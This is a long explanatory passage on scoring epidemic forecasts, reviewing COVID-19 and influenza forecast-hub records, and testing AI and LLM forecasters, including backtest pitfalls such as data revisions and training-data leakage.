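| Adviser A | 200 | 190 to 210 | 180 to 220 |
| Adviser B | 220 | 170 to 280 | 110 to 380 |
| Baseline | 200 | 160 to 240 | 100 to 300 |

If the hospitals admit 260 patients, Adviser A's score is:

```
median:        1/2  × (260 − 200)               = 30
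50% interval:  1/4  × [20 + 4 × (260 − 210)]    = 55
95% interval:  1/40 × [40 + 40 × (260 − 220)]   = 41
WIS:           (30 + 55 + 41) / 2.5             = 50.4
```

The same steps give the other scores. To keep the example short, all three repeat their forecasts the next week, when the hospitals admit 205 patients.

| | Admissions | Median part | 50% part | 95% part | WIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
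| Adviser A | 260 | 30 | 55 | 41 | 50.4 |
| Adviser B | 260 | 20 | 27.5 | 6.75 | 21.7 |
| Baseline | 260 | 30 | 40 | 5 | 30 |
| Adviser A | 205 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Adviser B | 205 | 7.5 | 27.5 | 6.75 | 16.7 |
| Baseline | 205 | 2.5 | 20 | 5 | 11 |

Over the two weeks, A averages 26.9, B 19.2 and the baseline 20.5. Dividing by the baseline's average gives the relative WIS, which is 1.31 for A and 0.94 for B. So A is worse than the baseline, which anyone could have produced without effort, and B is slightly better.

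### A confident adviser who is usually close

A and the baseline had the same median in both weeks, so A was no better at predicting where admissions were heading. They differed only in the width of their intervals. A's narrower intervals improved its score by 7.6 points in the quiet week and worsened it by 20.4 in the surge. Someone who remembers the second week, when A was off by only five admissions and had by far the best score, will want to rely on A more than its record justifies.

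The result depends on how often surges come. If only one week in ten is like the first, A's relative WIS falls to 0.63 and B's rises to 1.33. A beats the baseline as long as surge weeks make up less than about 27% of the record. A good score from a quiet summer is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in a surge, when a health officer most needs a forecast.

It also helps to average the scores for weeks of fast change separately, but only alongside the overall score. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* warns that scoring only turning points can favour models that regularly predict extreme changes, including changes that never happen.

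Officials should also look at coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated intervals. If one week in five is like the first, A still beats the baseline, with a relative WIS of 0.86, but its 95% intervals contain only 80% of the outcomes. Similarly, the IHME model in the Hub had a relative WIS of 0.79 for deaths, but its 95% intervals contained only 59% of the outcomes. An official who saw only the relative WIS might have thought it safe to plan for the top of the interval.

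Coverage is not useful on its own, because an adviser who always answers "between zero and a million" is never wrong. The usual aim is the narrowest intervals that are still calibrated, according to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022), a guide to free software that calculates all these scores. Adviser B's 50% interval contained both outcomes. If B's 50% intervals kept containing every outcome for months, they would be too wide, and B would be underconfident.

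### Which errors should count most

The WIS measures error in number of admissions, so large places and peak weeks dominate the average. Bracher and colleagues defend this weighting because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 people die is a worse failure than forecasting 2 when 4 die, although both are wrong by a factor of two.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, argue for also scoring the logarithms of the numbers. Epidemics grow by multiplication, and the ordinary scale penalizes underestimating growth less than overestimating it. If admissions reach 400, a forecast of 200 is off by 200 and a forecast of 800 is off by 400, but on the logarithmic scale the two errors are equal. For European forecasts, the ranking of models changed with the scale. The logarithmic scale penalized models more for missing the start of a wave and less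 for missing the downturn after a peak.

The start of a wave probably matters most for deciding when to prepare, which favors the logarithmic scale, while the ordinary scale is more useful for counting beds at the peak. An agency can report both. In the example the choice changes little, as the relative WIS on the logarithmic scale is 1.21 for A and 0.89 for B. If some counts are zero, the usual fix is to add 1 to every forecast and outcome before taking logarithms. The staff need to take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring, because taking the logarithm of the finished scores makes them improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, overconfident models got the best scores when the logarithm was taken afterward.

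Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, build an interval score around how large an error matters for the forecast's intended use. That makes sense for a hospital that can absorb five extra patients but not fifty. But it adds another setting that someone could adjust after seeing the results, so the staff should fix it in advance, along with the scale.

### Skipped questions and embarrassing answers

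An adviser can improve its average score by skipping difficult weeks. The Hub's evaluation of death forecasts included only models that had submitted complete forecasts for at least 25 of 51 places in at least 60% of the weeks. For each pair of models, it then took the ratio of their average scores on the outcomes that both had forecast. A model's relative WIS is the geometric mean of its ratios with all the others, scaled so that the baseline model scores 1. If every model forecasts every outcome, this equals the model's average score divided by the baseline's.

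Comparing models on shared questions removes the advantage of picking easy weeks, but it can't show how an adviser would have done in the weeks it skipped. If A had skipped the forecast before the surge, its relative WIS would be 3.4/11, or 0.31, and its overconfidence would have gone unnoticed. A county that scores only a few advisers could give an adviser the baseline's score for any week it skips, since the county would have had to use the baseline instead. A's relative WIS would then be 0.81. A would still benefit from skipping that week, but this is fair because an adviser that gives no forecast when its forecast would be unreliable is useful.

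Absurd forecasts should stay in the record too. Bosse and colleagues removed a few wildly wrong forecasts, under 0.2% of each model's total, to show the logarithmic scale's effect more clearly, but they say a regular evaluation should usually keep such forecasts. An official needs to know if an LLM sometimes writes 20,000 instead of 200, even if a person would spot the error. The agency can keep a second score for the forecasts as corrected by staff, provided staff make the corrections before the outcome is known.

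### When the data change afterwards

Hospitals and health departments revise their counts, sometimes by a lot, so a forecast that scores well in March can score badly in May. The county's question therefore names the source and the day on which the staff will read it. For its main evaluation of death forecasts, the Hub used the data as they stood on 16 November 2021 and ignored anything first published in the two weeks before. It also left out 11 cases in which the weekly number of deaths was negative because an authority had changed how it counted deaths.

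The baseline should use only the figures that were available when the adviser made its forecast, because corrected data would give it information the adviser did not have. Bad data can also make the baseline less accurate. When a state reported a large backlog of deaths in one week, "same as last week" repeated the error, and the other models generally did better. Part of an adviser's lead over the baseline may come from a few such weeks.

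*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* repeated all its scoring with a second source of data and found similar overall results. Any agency with two sources can do the same with little extra work. Someone who hasn't seen the scores should decide whether to exclude a week because of faulty data.

### How many forecasts are enough

Two weeks of scores are far too few. For a rough test, the staff can subtract the baseline's score from the adviser's each week. The average difference starts to mean something when it is about twice its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the weekly differences divided by the square root of the number of weeks. If weeks like the two in the example were equally common, this would take:

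```
weeks needed = (2 × standard deviation / average difference)²
Adviser A:     (2 × 14 / 6.4)²  = about 20
Adviser B:     (2 × 7 / 1.3)²   = about 116
```

So it would take about five months to show that A is worse than the baseline, and more than two years to show that B is better. After a single season, a relative WIS of 0.94 is not enough to distinguish a model from the baseline.

Coverage also takes time to measure. Suppose an adviser's 95% intervals contain only 80% of outcomes in the long run. Over ten forecasts, the adviser has a 38% chance of missing at most once, which would be unlikely to cause concern. Over 50 forecasts, it has a 95% chance of missing at least six times, while a well-calibrated adviser has only a 4% chance of missing that often.

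All these figures assume that each forecast is a separate test, which is too optimistic. An adviser that misses the start of a wave will often be wrong for several weeks, and in many places at once. If the correlation between one week's score difference and the next is 0.5, then 60 weeks carry roughly as much information as 20 independent ones. Asking about ten hospitals in the same week doesn't give ten separate tests either. Standard statistical tests don't solve the problem. Bracher and colleagues note that the most common one has no widely accepted version for forecasts that span several places, and Bosse, Gruson and colleagues advise against formal tests of calibration in most practical settings. It is more honest to report the number of weeks and waves in the record than the number of forecasts.

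A county three weeks into an outbreak won't have 20 weeks of scores. Officials can add questions from past epidemics, though the answers may have been in an LLM's training data. Until the record is longer, the county can't tell whether A or B is the better adviser, but one very large miss is enough reason to stop planning around A's intervals. A gave a 2.5% chance to anything above 220 admissions, and the hospitals admitted 260.

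## How well the COVID-19 forecasts did, and when they failed

A county three weeks into an outbreak has almost no forecast scores of its own, but the COVID-19 forecast hubs scored dozens of teams through several waves. Officials can use those records to get some idea of how accurate a good adviser can be in a pandemic, and when even the best go wrong.

### Forecasts of deaths

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* scored 28 models on their forecasts of weekly deaths in 55 places (the 50 US states, four other jurisdictions and the whole country) over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The Hub itself produced two of the models, the baseline and an ensemble that for most of the period took the median of all the teams' forecasts.

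For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, 18 of the other 27 models beat the baseline, which predicted "same as last week". The ensemble did best, with a relative WIS of 0.61, meaning 39% less error than the baseline. The two best individual models scored 0.63 and 0.64, and the worst scored 3.17. Three of the seven best individual models used only counts of cases, hospital patients and deaths, so a vendor's long list of data sources is weak evidence of accuracy.

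The ensemble rarely gave the best forecast for a given place and week, and did so less often than any other model. But it was the only one to beat the baseline in every place, and the only one to rank in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts. Every other model, including the poor ones, sometimes came first, so a few impressive forecasts are not good evidence that an adviser is reliable.

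Most models' 95% intervals were too narrow. Only three of the 28 models had intervals that contained at least 90% of the outcomes, and the ensemble barely reached that level. Three others had intervals that contained about a third of the outcomes.

Error also grew as teams forecast further ahead, and was about 76% higher at four weeks than at one week. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error at that range was 2.9 to 4 times their one-week error (the paper's abstract gives three to five times). Most of the increase came from forecasts that were too low, because the models did not allow enough for deaths rising again. Yet 19 models beat the baseline at four weeks and only 11 at one week, because the baseline, which repeats last week's figure, lost accuracy even faster. A model can therefore be worth consulting about next month even though its forecast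 will be much less accurate than for next week.

*A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) reported less favorable results. It compared four-week-ahead forecasts of deaths in 2021 on 1,572 outcomes that all the models had forecast, and most models did worse than the baseline. Its method penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the WIS does, which may explain much of the difference. The Hub's ensemble did well on both measures, so its good performance is better established than any count of how many models beat the baseline.

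### Forecasts of cases

Cases usually rise before deaths do, so a good case forecast would give officials more time to act. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts by 24 teams, and the results were much worse. The abstract says that most forecasts outperformed the baseline, but only 7 of 22 models did so at state level and 11 at national level. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of the outcomes at the national, state or county level. Most models also did worse relative to the baseline in places with fewer people.

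Lopez and colleagues used estimates of the reproduction number to sort the weeks into four phases: rising, peak, falling and trough. Compared with the baseline's average score, most models did better in troughs and at peaks, and worse when cases were rising or falling. The baseline always predicts no change, and it outscored most of the teams during rises and falls only because its intervals were wider.

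CDC began posting the ensemble's case forecasts in August 2020. In November, as the winter wave began, fewer than half of the case counts reported across the states fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals, even for forecasts one week ahead. That share fell below half again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew, and CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. The last set it posted had the highest error on record, and most places reported case counts outside the 95% intervals at one, two, three and four weeks ahead.

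CDC knew about the problem because it checked coverage as outcomes came in, but 13 months passed between the first clear failure and the decision to stop. An agency using an AI forecaster could decide at the start how many misses would make it stop.

LNQ-ens1 had the best record in this evaluation. It combined three machine-learning models, using weights its developers set by hand each week. It was the only model whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of the outcomes at all three geographic levels. But its developers stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so nobody knows how accurate it would have been during the Delta and Omicron waves.

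In *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024) examined case forecasts four weeks ahead. About two thirds of the models were less accurate than a forecast of no change, and a third were less accurate than a straight line through recent cases. They worried that publishing such models on CDC's website made them look officially endorsed. Their measure, the average percentage error, ignores the forecasts' prediction intervals, and Colonna and colleagues note that it favours models that predict too low. Chharia and colleagues also found ensembles no better than other models, but this is weak evidence against the Hub's ensemble because their "ensemble" group mixed it with many others and included the Hub's baseline.

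Forecasts from Europe's hub showed a similar contrast between cases and deaths. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) scored a year of forecasts for 32 countries, starting in March 2021. For cases, the ensemble's median relative WIS worsened from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four weeks, barely better than the baseline. For deaths, it worsened only from 0.69 to 0.76. The median score for the individual models was 1.04, slightly worse than the baseline. Sherratt and colleagues excluded weeks affected by large data revisions, so an official working with live figures might see somewhat worse results.

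### Why deaths were easier and turning points harder

People who die of COVID-19 usually die weeks after infection, and many of them appear in the case counts first. A model of deaths can therefore use cases as an early warning, but models of cases have no equally clear signal. Lopez and colleagues point out that hospital forecasts in France also used local case reports and also did well.

Sherratt and colleagues give other reasons. The delay between infection and death varies a lot from person to person, so the deaths from a sharp spike in infections are spread over several weeks. Countries also reported deaths more consistently than cases, and gradual vaccination slowed the changes in deaths. COVID-19 typically passes from one person to the next in less than a week. A four-week case forecast therefore covers at least four rounds of transmission, and it fails if people's behaviour or the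 amount of testing changes in any of them.

Deaths are easier to forecast partly because they come well after infection, which also limits how useful the forecasts are. A reliable forecast of next week's deaths can help hospitals plan staffing, but it comes too late to prevent most of the infections that cause those deaths.

Turning points were the hardest weeks to forecast. Suppose a region has 1,000 cases a week, and cases have been growing by 25% a week. Transmission then drops, and cases start to shrink by 20% a week.

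| | Next week | In four weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old trend continues | 1,250 | 2,441 |
| Trend turns now | 800 | 410 |
| Error from extending the old trend | 1.6 times too high | 6 times too high |

The case counts look the same in both rows on the day of the forecast. New variants, changes in behaviour and fading immunity show up in the counts only later. Of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, only three assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period.

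The models tended to continue the old trend. They predicted too few cases and deaths when numbers were rising and too many when they were falling. Lopez and colleagues also found that forecasts giving at least a 75% chance of a rise were most common at the peak, just as cases were about to stop rising.

The ensemble's death forecasts had the same problem. In North Dakota's wave in late 2020 and Florida's in summer 2021, its 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, they contained at least 95% but were too wide to have been much help in planning.

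Forecasts could fail even when policies were steady. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers early 2021, when restrictions in both countries were fairly stable. Many models beat the baseline up to four weeks ahead, but they struggled to predict the rebound in March, when the Alpha variant took over.

### The record since COVID-19

CDC's influenza forecasting challenge, FluSight, is older than the COVID-19 hub and is still running. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten seasons between 2014 and 2025. No type of model was consistently the best, whether statistical, machine-learning or based on transmission equations. The challenge's ensemble was among the top forecasts every season.

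Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, though the link was statistically significant in only four seasons. Practice may have helped, or the weaker teams may have dropped out sooner. Either way, a newly built AI forecaster has no history of taking part, even if the company selling it does.

CDC's state forecasts of flu hospital admissions cover only the current week and the next two (*Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 14, 2026*, 2026). For whole seasons, CDC publishes an outlook that describes in words how the coming winter will compare with the last. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* compares the August 2025 outlook with what happened. The figures below are peak weekly hospital admissions per 100,000 people, and RSV is respiratory syncytial virus.

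| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change | Outlook | CDC's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19, flu and RSV combined | 19.5 | 16.6 | −15% | Within 20% of last season | As expected |
| COVID-19 | 4.2 | 2.0 | −52% | Within 20%, or higher | Not as expected |
| RSV | 3.9 | 3.0 | −23% | Within 20% | As expected |

CDC acknowledges that it was wrong about COVID-19. But it describes the RSV peak as "approximately 20% lower" and counts it as within 20%, although the drop from 3.9 to 3.0 was 23%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even a drop from 3.85 to 3.05 would be almost 21%.

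This one verdict matters little, and there is no sign of bad faith. But people who already know the outcome can easily be generous in a close case, especially with their own forecast, and a long record may contain dozens of close cases. CDC could have avoided the problem by writing in August that the outlook would count as right if the peak was between 3.12 and 4.68. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reported that the ensemble did not clearly dominate the individual models. That finding is easier to believe because the researchers had registered their plan before seeing the results.

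The correct forecast of the combined peak also shows little skill, because "within 20% of last season" is close to what a baseline of "same as last season" would predict. Influenza caused most of the admissions in the peak week, so the correct combined forecast hid the large error on COVID-19.

### The dispute over whether forecasting failed

In mid-2020, before most of this record existed, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that epidemic forecasts had a poor history and had now misled governments. They noted that New York's governor had cited projections that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April it had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. Another model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia reopening, but 896 people died. They blamed, among other things, poor early data, unrealistic assumptions,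 undisclosed methods and groupthink. They also objected that the models counted COVID-19 patients but ignored the harm from lockdowns, such as people with heart attacks avoiding hospitals.

Those errors were huge, and officials had relied on some of the numbers. But many of the examples are long-range projections that depended on assumptions about behaviour, rather than forecasts for the next four weeks like the hubs'.

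Ioannidis and colleagues also criticised short-term forecasts. On 3 June 2020, eight models in the US Hub predicted between 2,419 and 11,190 deaths for the week ending 4 July. The paper's figure of 516 deaths a day for that week implies a total of about 3,600. The models' range therefore contained the outcome, but an official who relied on the highest forecast would have expected about three times as many deaths as occurred.

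One of the paper's examples also shows the danger of judging a forecast too early. The August 2020 version lists a June warning from Ashish Jha, then director of the Harvard Global Health Institute, among the predictions about reopening. Jha said the US would pass 200,000 deaths in September if 800 to 1,000 people kept dying each day. The paper noted that daily deaths had since fallen well below that, then risen again. The US did pass 200,000 deaths in September.

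Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) gave the main reply in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. They agreed that the forecasts were bad but thought the critics were also wrong, because nobody should predict a pandemic's size with a single number. Pandemic deaths are "fat-tailed", which means rare, enormous events dominate the average. By their estimate, each doubling of the death toll reduces the chance of a pandemic at least that deadly by less than half. If that holds for ever larger pandemics, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average of past pandemics never settles on a value as more occur.

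Taleb and colleagues also stress that small errors grow over time. If cases rise by 12% a day instead of 10%, there will be about 13% more cases after a week but almost three times as many after two months. They conclude that officials should plan for extremes, and that great uncertainty is a reason to act early instead of waiting for better data. They add that nobody can judge a forecast by its later accuracy if it changes what people do.

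Ioannidis and colleagues answered that the estimate rests on 72 of the most noticed outbreaks in history and leaves out countless small ones. They said serious modellers already forecast whole distributions. They also asked whether officials should prepare for an extreme with a 0.1% chance or one with a 0.001% chance, and what they should give up to do so, since lockdowns can do extreme harm too. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed both papers in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020). He agreed with Taleb that single-number forecasts are close to useless, but thought that forecasting a whole distribution is very hard.

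The hubs' scores show that short-term forecasting of deaths worked better than the title of Ioannidis and colleagues' paper, "Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed", suggests, though they cannot settle how large a pandemic officials should prepare for. The hubs asked for forecasts of only the next few weeks, with intervals as well as a single number. Changes in behaviour affect deaths less over that time, because most people who will die in the next two weeks have already caught the virus. "Failed" is a fair description of many early long-range predictions and of case forecasts during surges, but not of the ensemble's death forecasts. Ioannidis and colleagues did not want to abandon forecasting, and they praised the teams that had published their predictions and data openly.

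### What a good average is worth when the trend turns

A good average record mostly reflects ordinary weeks, because there are more of them. Suppose an adviser's 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes in ordinary weeks but only 50% in weeks when a wave takes off. If a wave takes off in one week in ten, the overall coverage is 90.5%, about the same as the Hub ensemble's for deaths. An official who knows only the average would expect the adviser to miss about one time in ten, even in the weeks when a wave takes off and the chance of a miss is one in two.

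During a rise, most outcomes that fall outside the interval are above it. The chance that admissions exceed the top of the adviser's 95% interval could then be close to 50%, when it should be 2.5%. A hospital that planned for the top of the interval would run out of beds far more often than it expected.

Officials often have some warning that a trend may be about to turn, such as a new variant, the start of a school term, or cases rising while admissions are still flat. In those weeks they should look at how the adviser did at the start of earlier waves and give much less weight to its overall average. They can't do this for an adviser that has been tested only in a quiet summer.

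COVID-19 case forecasts did worse when the epidemic was growing, when the population was small, and when they were made for several weeks ahead. All three conditions apply to the invented county, which has a growing epidemic, 400,000 people, 60 patients in hospital and 250 beds, and whose health officer wants to know about the next four weeks. Hospital numbers are probably easier to predict than cases, because cases give some warning. But an adviser with an excellent average record could easily be wrong about when the county's beds will fill, and while the epidemic is growing, the more likely mistake is to predict a date that is too late.

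## Testing an AI forecaster before relying on it

The forecast hubs could judge their teams by months of published forecasts. A company selling an AI forecaster to a health agency will more often show a backtest, a test on past events with known outcomes. It might report that its system would have beaten the Hub's ensemble last winter. Even if every calculation is correct, the system may do worse in use than in the backtest. An LLM's training data may include accounts of how the epidemic ended, the test data may include corrections made after the forecast date, and the company may be showing the best of many attempts.

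### How a backtest can flatter an AI

The training data of an LLM trained in 2025 includes many accounts of the winter of 2020. If someone gives the LLM eight weeks of hospital counts from Philadelphia, ending in November 2020, and asks for the next week's count, it can draw on later news reports as well as on the numbers. If it has web search, it can look the answer up. Removing names and dates makes this harder, but the LLM may still recognize a well-known wave from its shape. Staff can check for this by comparing the LLM with the baseline on weeks before and after the LLM's training data ends. If the LLM beats the baseline only on the earlier weeks, it was probably recalling what happened instead of forecasting it.

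Late corrections to the data can make any forecaster look better in a backtest than it would have done at the time, whether or not it uses an LLM. Suppose hospitals first report 180 admissions for last week, and late reports raise the figure to 240 over the following month. A team forecasting at the time would start from 180, but a backtest that uses today's files would start from 240, which includes 60 admissions that had not yet been reported.

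The number of attempts matters because scores are partly luck. Suppose a developer tries many forecasting methods that are all only as accurate as the baseline. In the long run, each would have a relative WIS (its error divided by the baseline's) of 1.00. In a short backtest, luck typically moves each score up or down by about 0.10, and the developer reports only the best score.

| Methods tried | Average score of the best one in the backtest | Its expected score in the next test |
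| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

With only 20 methods, there is a 75% chance that at least one appears to beat the baseline by 15% or more. Similar methods tend to be lucky together, so the effect is usually smaller than in the table. But an agency can't interpret a backtest without knowing how many methods the developer tried. The developer can avoid this problem by choosing a method on one set of weeks and then scoring it once on another. If the developer revises the method after seeing that score, the agency needs a third set.

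### Google's system on past data and in real time

The best-known AI result in epidemic forecasting shows how much these problems can matter. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* presents Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). An LLM writes forecasting programs, ERA scores them on past data, and the LLM rewrites the more promising ones. Each search covered 2,000 programs. For each part of the 2024–25 season, ERA chose a program by its scores on the previous six weeks and used it to forecast COVID-19 admissions for the following weeks. ERA's average WIS was 26, against 29 for the CDC hub's ensemble.

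ERA chose each program using earlier weeks than the ones the program forecast, so luck in choosing programs probably doesn't explain this lead. The paper's other claim, that 14 of Google's methods beat the ensemble, is weaker. Google's researchers had ERA rebuild eight of the hub teams' methods, combine them in 28 pairs, and try further ideas from two other AI tools. At 2,000 programs per search, that is more than 70,000 in total. Nine of the resulting methods failed to beat even the hub's simple baseline. The comparison covered 52 states and territories but only three forecast dates, all in April 2025, so it is poor evidence about which of the 14 methods would do well in another season.

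Data revisions were a bigger problem. Google used the figures as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the whole season, while the hub's teams had used what hospitals had reported at the time. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) sorted the forecasts by how much the latest figure available at the time was later revised. The table gives ERA's WIS divided by the ensemble's.

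| Later change in the latest figure | ERA's WIS relative to the ensemble's |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |
| All forecasts | 0.89 |

Where the figures were hardly revised, ERA and the ensemble were equally accurate. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of ERA's total lead, and the forecasts dated 28 December 2024, when holidays had disrupted reporting, accounted for 28%. Heavily revised weeks may be harder to forecast for other reasons, so the table alone doesn't prove that revisions caused the lead. But in those nine cases the ensemble had clearly started from a wrong figure that ERA was never given. Bracher and Funk conclude that revised data explain nearly all of the lead, and add that matching the ensemble would still be impressive.

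Google then entered a new version in the live hubs. According to Google Research, the model began submitting weekly flu forecasts for every state in November 2025, and also joined the hubs for COVID-19 and RSV. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists it among the contributors to the agency's forecasts. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model consistently matched or beat the hub ensembles for all three diseases over the 2025–26 season. It topped the leaderboards for all three, and Bracher and Funk call its live performance convincing.

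The backtest was misleading, but the forecaster turned out to be good. Both can be true because the new version combined several programs instead of choosing one, and because relative performance varies from season to season. One of the paper's co-authors, Nicholas Reich, runs public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, but the forecasts were submitted before the outcomes were known, so others can rescore them.

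Over one winter, forecasting software written by AI was therefore at least as accurate as the best human-built ensemble for three familiar diseases. That winter was a fairly easy test for COVID-19 forecasts because the peak was low. The system also forecast RSV adequately with little past data, but RSV returns every winter and doctors have known it for decades. The 2026–27 season is too recent to add much evidence.

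Another machine-learning system has worked in real time on a different task, predicting when respiratory disease outbreaks would start in each US state. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which combines Google searches with health data. An earlier version of the study, *A prospective real time early warning system to anticipate onsets and peaks*, reports that the system detected 98% of outbreak onsets in the 2024–25 season, five weeks ahead on average. An official would also need to know its false alarm rate, because a system that gave a warning every week would never miss an outbreak.

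### LLMs that make the forecast themselves

In ERA, the LLM writes a program, and the program makes the forecast. A health officer with a chatbot is more likely to ask the LLM for the forecast directly, and the evidence that such forecasts are accurate is much weaker.

Makkuni and Joshi (2026), in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, gave GPT-5 eight weeks of COVID-19 patient numbers from each of 60 Pennsylvania counties and asked it to predict the next week's. They also tried a hybrid: GPT-5 predicted intensive care beds, ventilator use and online searches about loss of smell, and a statistical model used those predictions to make the forecast. The table shows the average error in counties with low, medium and high patient numbers.

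| | Few | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as last week | 23.8% | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| Extending the recent trend | 26.5% | 22.5% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5 | 25.4% | 22.6% | 19.6% |
| Hybrid | 31.2% | 24.9% | 18.8% |

GPT-5 was about as good as the two simple methods in the first two groups and worse in the third. Its forecasts also lagged changes in the trend by about a week. The "same as last week" forecast beat the hybrid in all three groups, though Makkuni and Joshi favour the hybrid because it beat the same kind of statistical model without GPT-5's help.

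The prompts named the county and gave the real dates, from 2020 to 2022, so GPT-5 could have drawn on training data about what happened. That could only have improved its scores, so the disappointing result is more believable than a good one would have been. However, the patient numbers were 14-day averages, so each week's figure shared about half its data with the previous week's, which favours a forecast of "same as last week". GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

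*Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 AI models on forecasting influenza in ten US regions one to four weeks ahead, using only the data available on each forecast date. The LLM-based methods, which adapt a language model to process series of numbers, did worse than models designed for numbers. Jafari and colleagues suggest that turning counts into something like words loses information about how steeply they are rising. Their own model ranked first, which is a reason for some caution about that ranking, but not about the LLMs' poor results. They scored only single-number forecasts, so the study doesn't show whether any model's prediction intervals were reliable.

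Some general models for forecasting series of numbers need no training on the disease. *Chronos-2* (2026) describes one and reports that it beat the ensemble of Europe's RespiCast hub at longer ranges. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) describes the hub, which collects forecasts of respiratory illness one to four weeks ahead for 26 countries. An agency should ask whether the comparison used the data as they stood each week, because ERA's first result failed on that point.

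An LLM may be more useful for predicting how people will behave. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs diaries in which French people had listed whom they met on a normal day before the pandemic. The LLM predicted which of those meetings each person would keep, given the current rules and the state of the epidemic. An ordinary epidemic model then used the remaining contacts to forecast hospital admissions. Across 13 weekly forecast dates in autumn 2020, these forecasts had an average weighted interval score (WIS) of 1,298, where lower is better. The same epidemic model scored 2,443 when it used data on people's movements instead, and three statistical methods scored 3,047 or worse. The best statistical method did equally well one week ahead, so the LLM-based forecasts were better than it only at two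 to four weeks.

To limit leakage, Mao and colleagues withheld the dates and the name of the disease from the LLM. The results stayed similar when they removed more clues or revealed the episode. That could mean the LLM wasn't using its memory, or that it recognised the episode every time. The largest errors came just before France's second lockdown, when the system assumed that the existing rules would continue and predicted too many contacts. This is mild evidence against memory, since an LLM drawing on it might have predicted the lockdown. But the test covered 13 consecutive weeks of one wave in one country, which contain very few turning points, and Mao and colleagues say the system still needs testing in a new epidemic.

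Two other systems need the same caution because both developed out of work on COVID-19, which an LLM's training data may cover. PandemicLLM, described in BioTechniques' *AI tool for forecasting infectious disease risk*, converts several kinds of data into a form that an LLM can use, to cope with new variants and policies. *EpiEvolve* (2026) presents an agent that turns each week's errors into notes for the next forecast. When a new COVID-19 variant took over, the agent recovered faster than its competitors.

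*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey from August 2026, finds that LLMs may approach the accuracy of a crowd of ordinary forecasters on selected sets of general questions about future events, such as who will win an election. It still treats expert forecasters as harder to match, but newer models have come out since, and they may have narrowed or closed the gap. Even beating the experts on such questions would be little evidence that an LLM can predict hospital admissions, because LLMs given only a prompt can be less accurate than statistical baselines at forecasting series of numbers, and small changes in the input can alter their forecasts.

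### Testing on past and invented outbreaks

An agency can start with the cheapest tests, such as replaying a past season week by week and giving the AI only the figures available on each date. Bracher and Funk point to archives that keep old versions of US health data. If no archive covers the county's own hospitals, the agency can start saving a dated copy of its data every week, which costs almost nothing and makes a fair replay possible next year.

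The replay should include weeks when a wave took off or peaked. Many of the best examples come from COVID-19, so they may be in an LLM's training data. To make them harder to recognize, staff can remove the names and dates and multiply every count by the same number, such as 1.7. The LLM may still recognize some of them, so failing the test is more informative than passing it. An AI that misses the takeoff of a wave that may be in its training data will probably miss the next one too.

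Good performance at past peaks may not carry over to a new disease. In *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025) lowered forecasts near peaks to allow for the shrinking number of people left to infect. On past data, this reduced the US ensemble's error by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% before and during peaks. But the method estimates the size of the correction from earlier forecasts, and in a simulated epidemic it made no correction until the first wave began to slow. It would therefore give little warning of a new pathogen's first peak.

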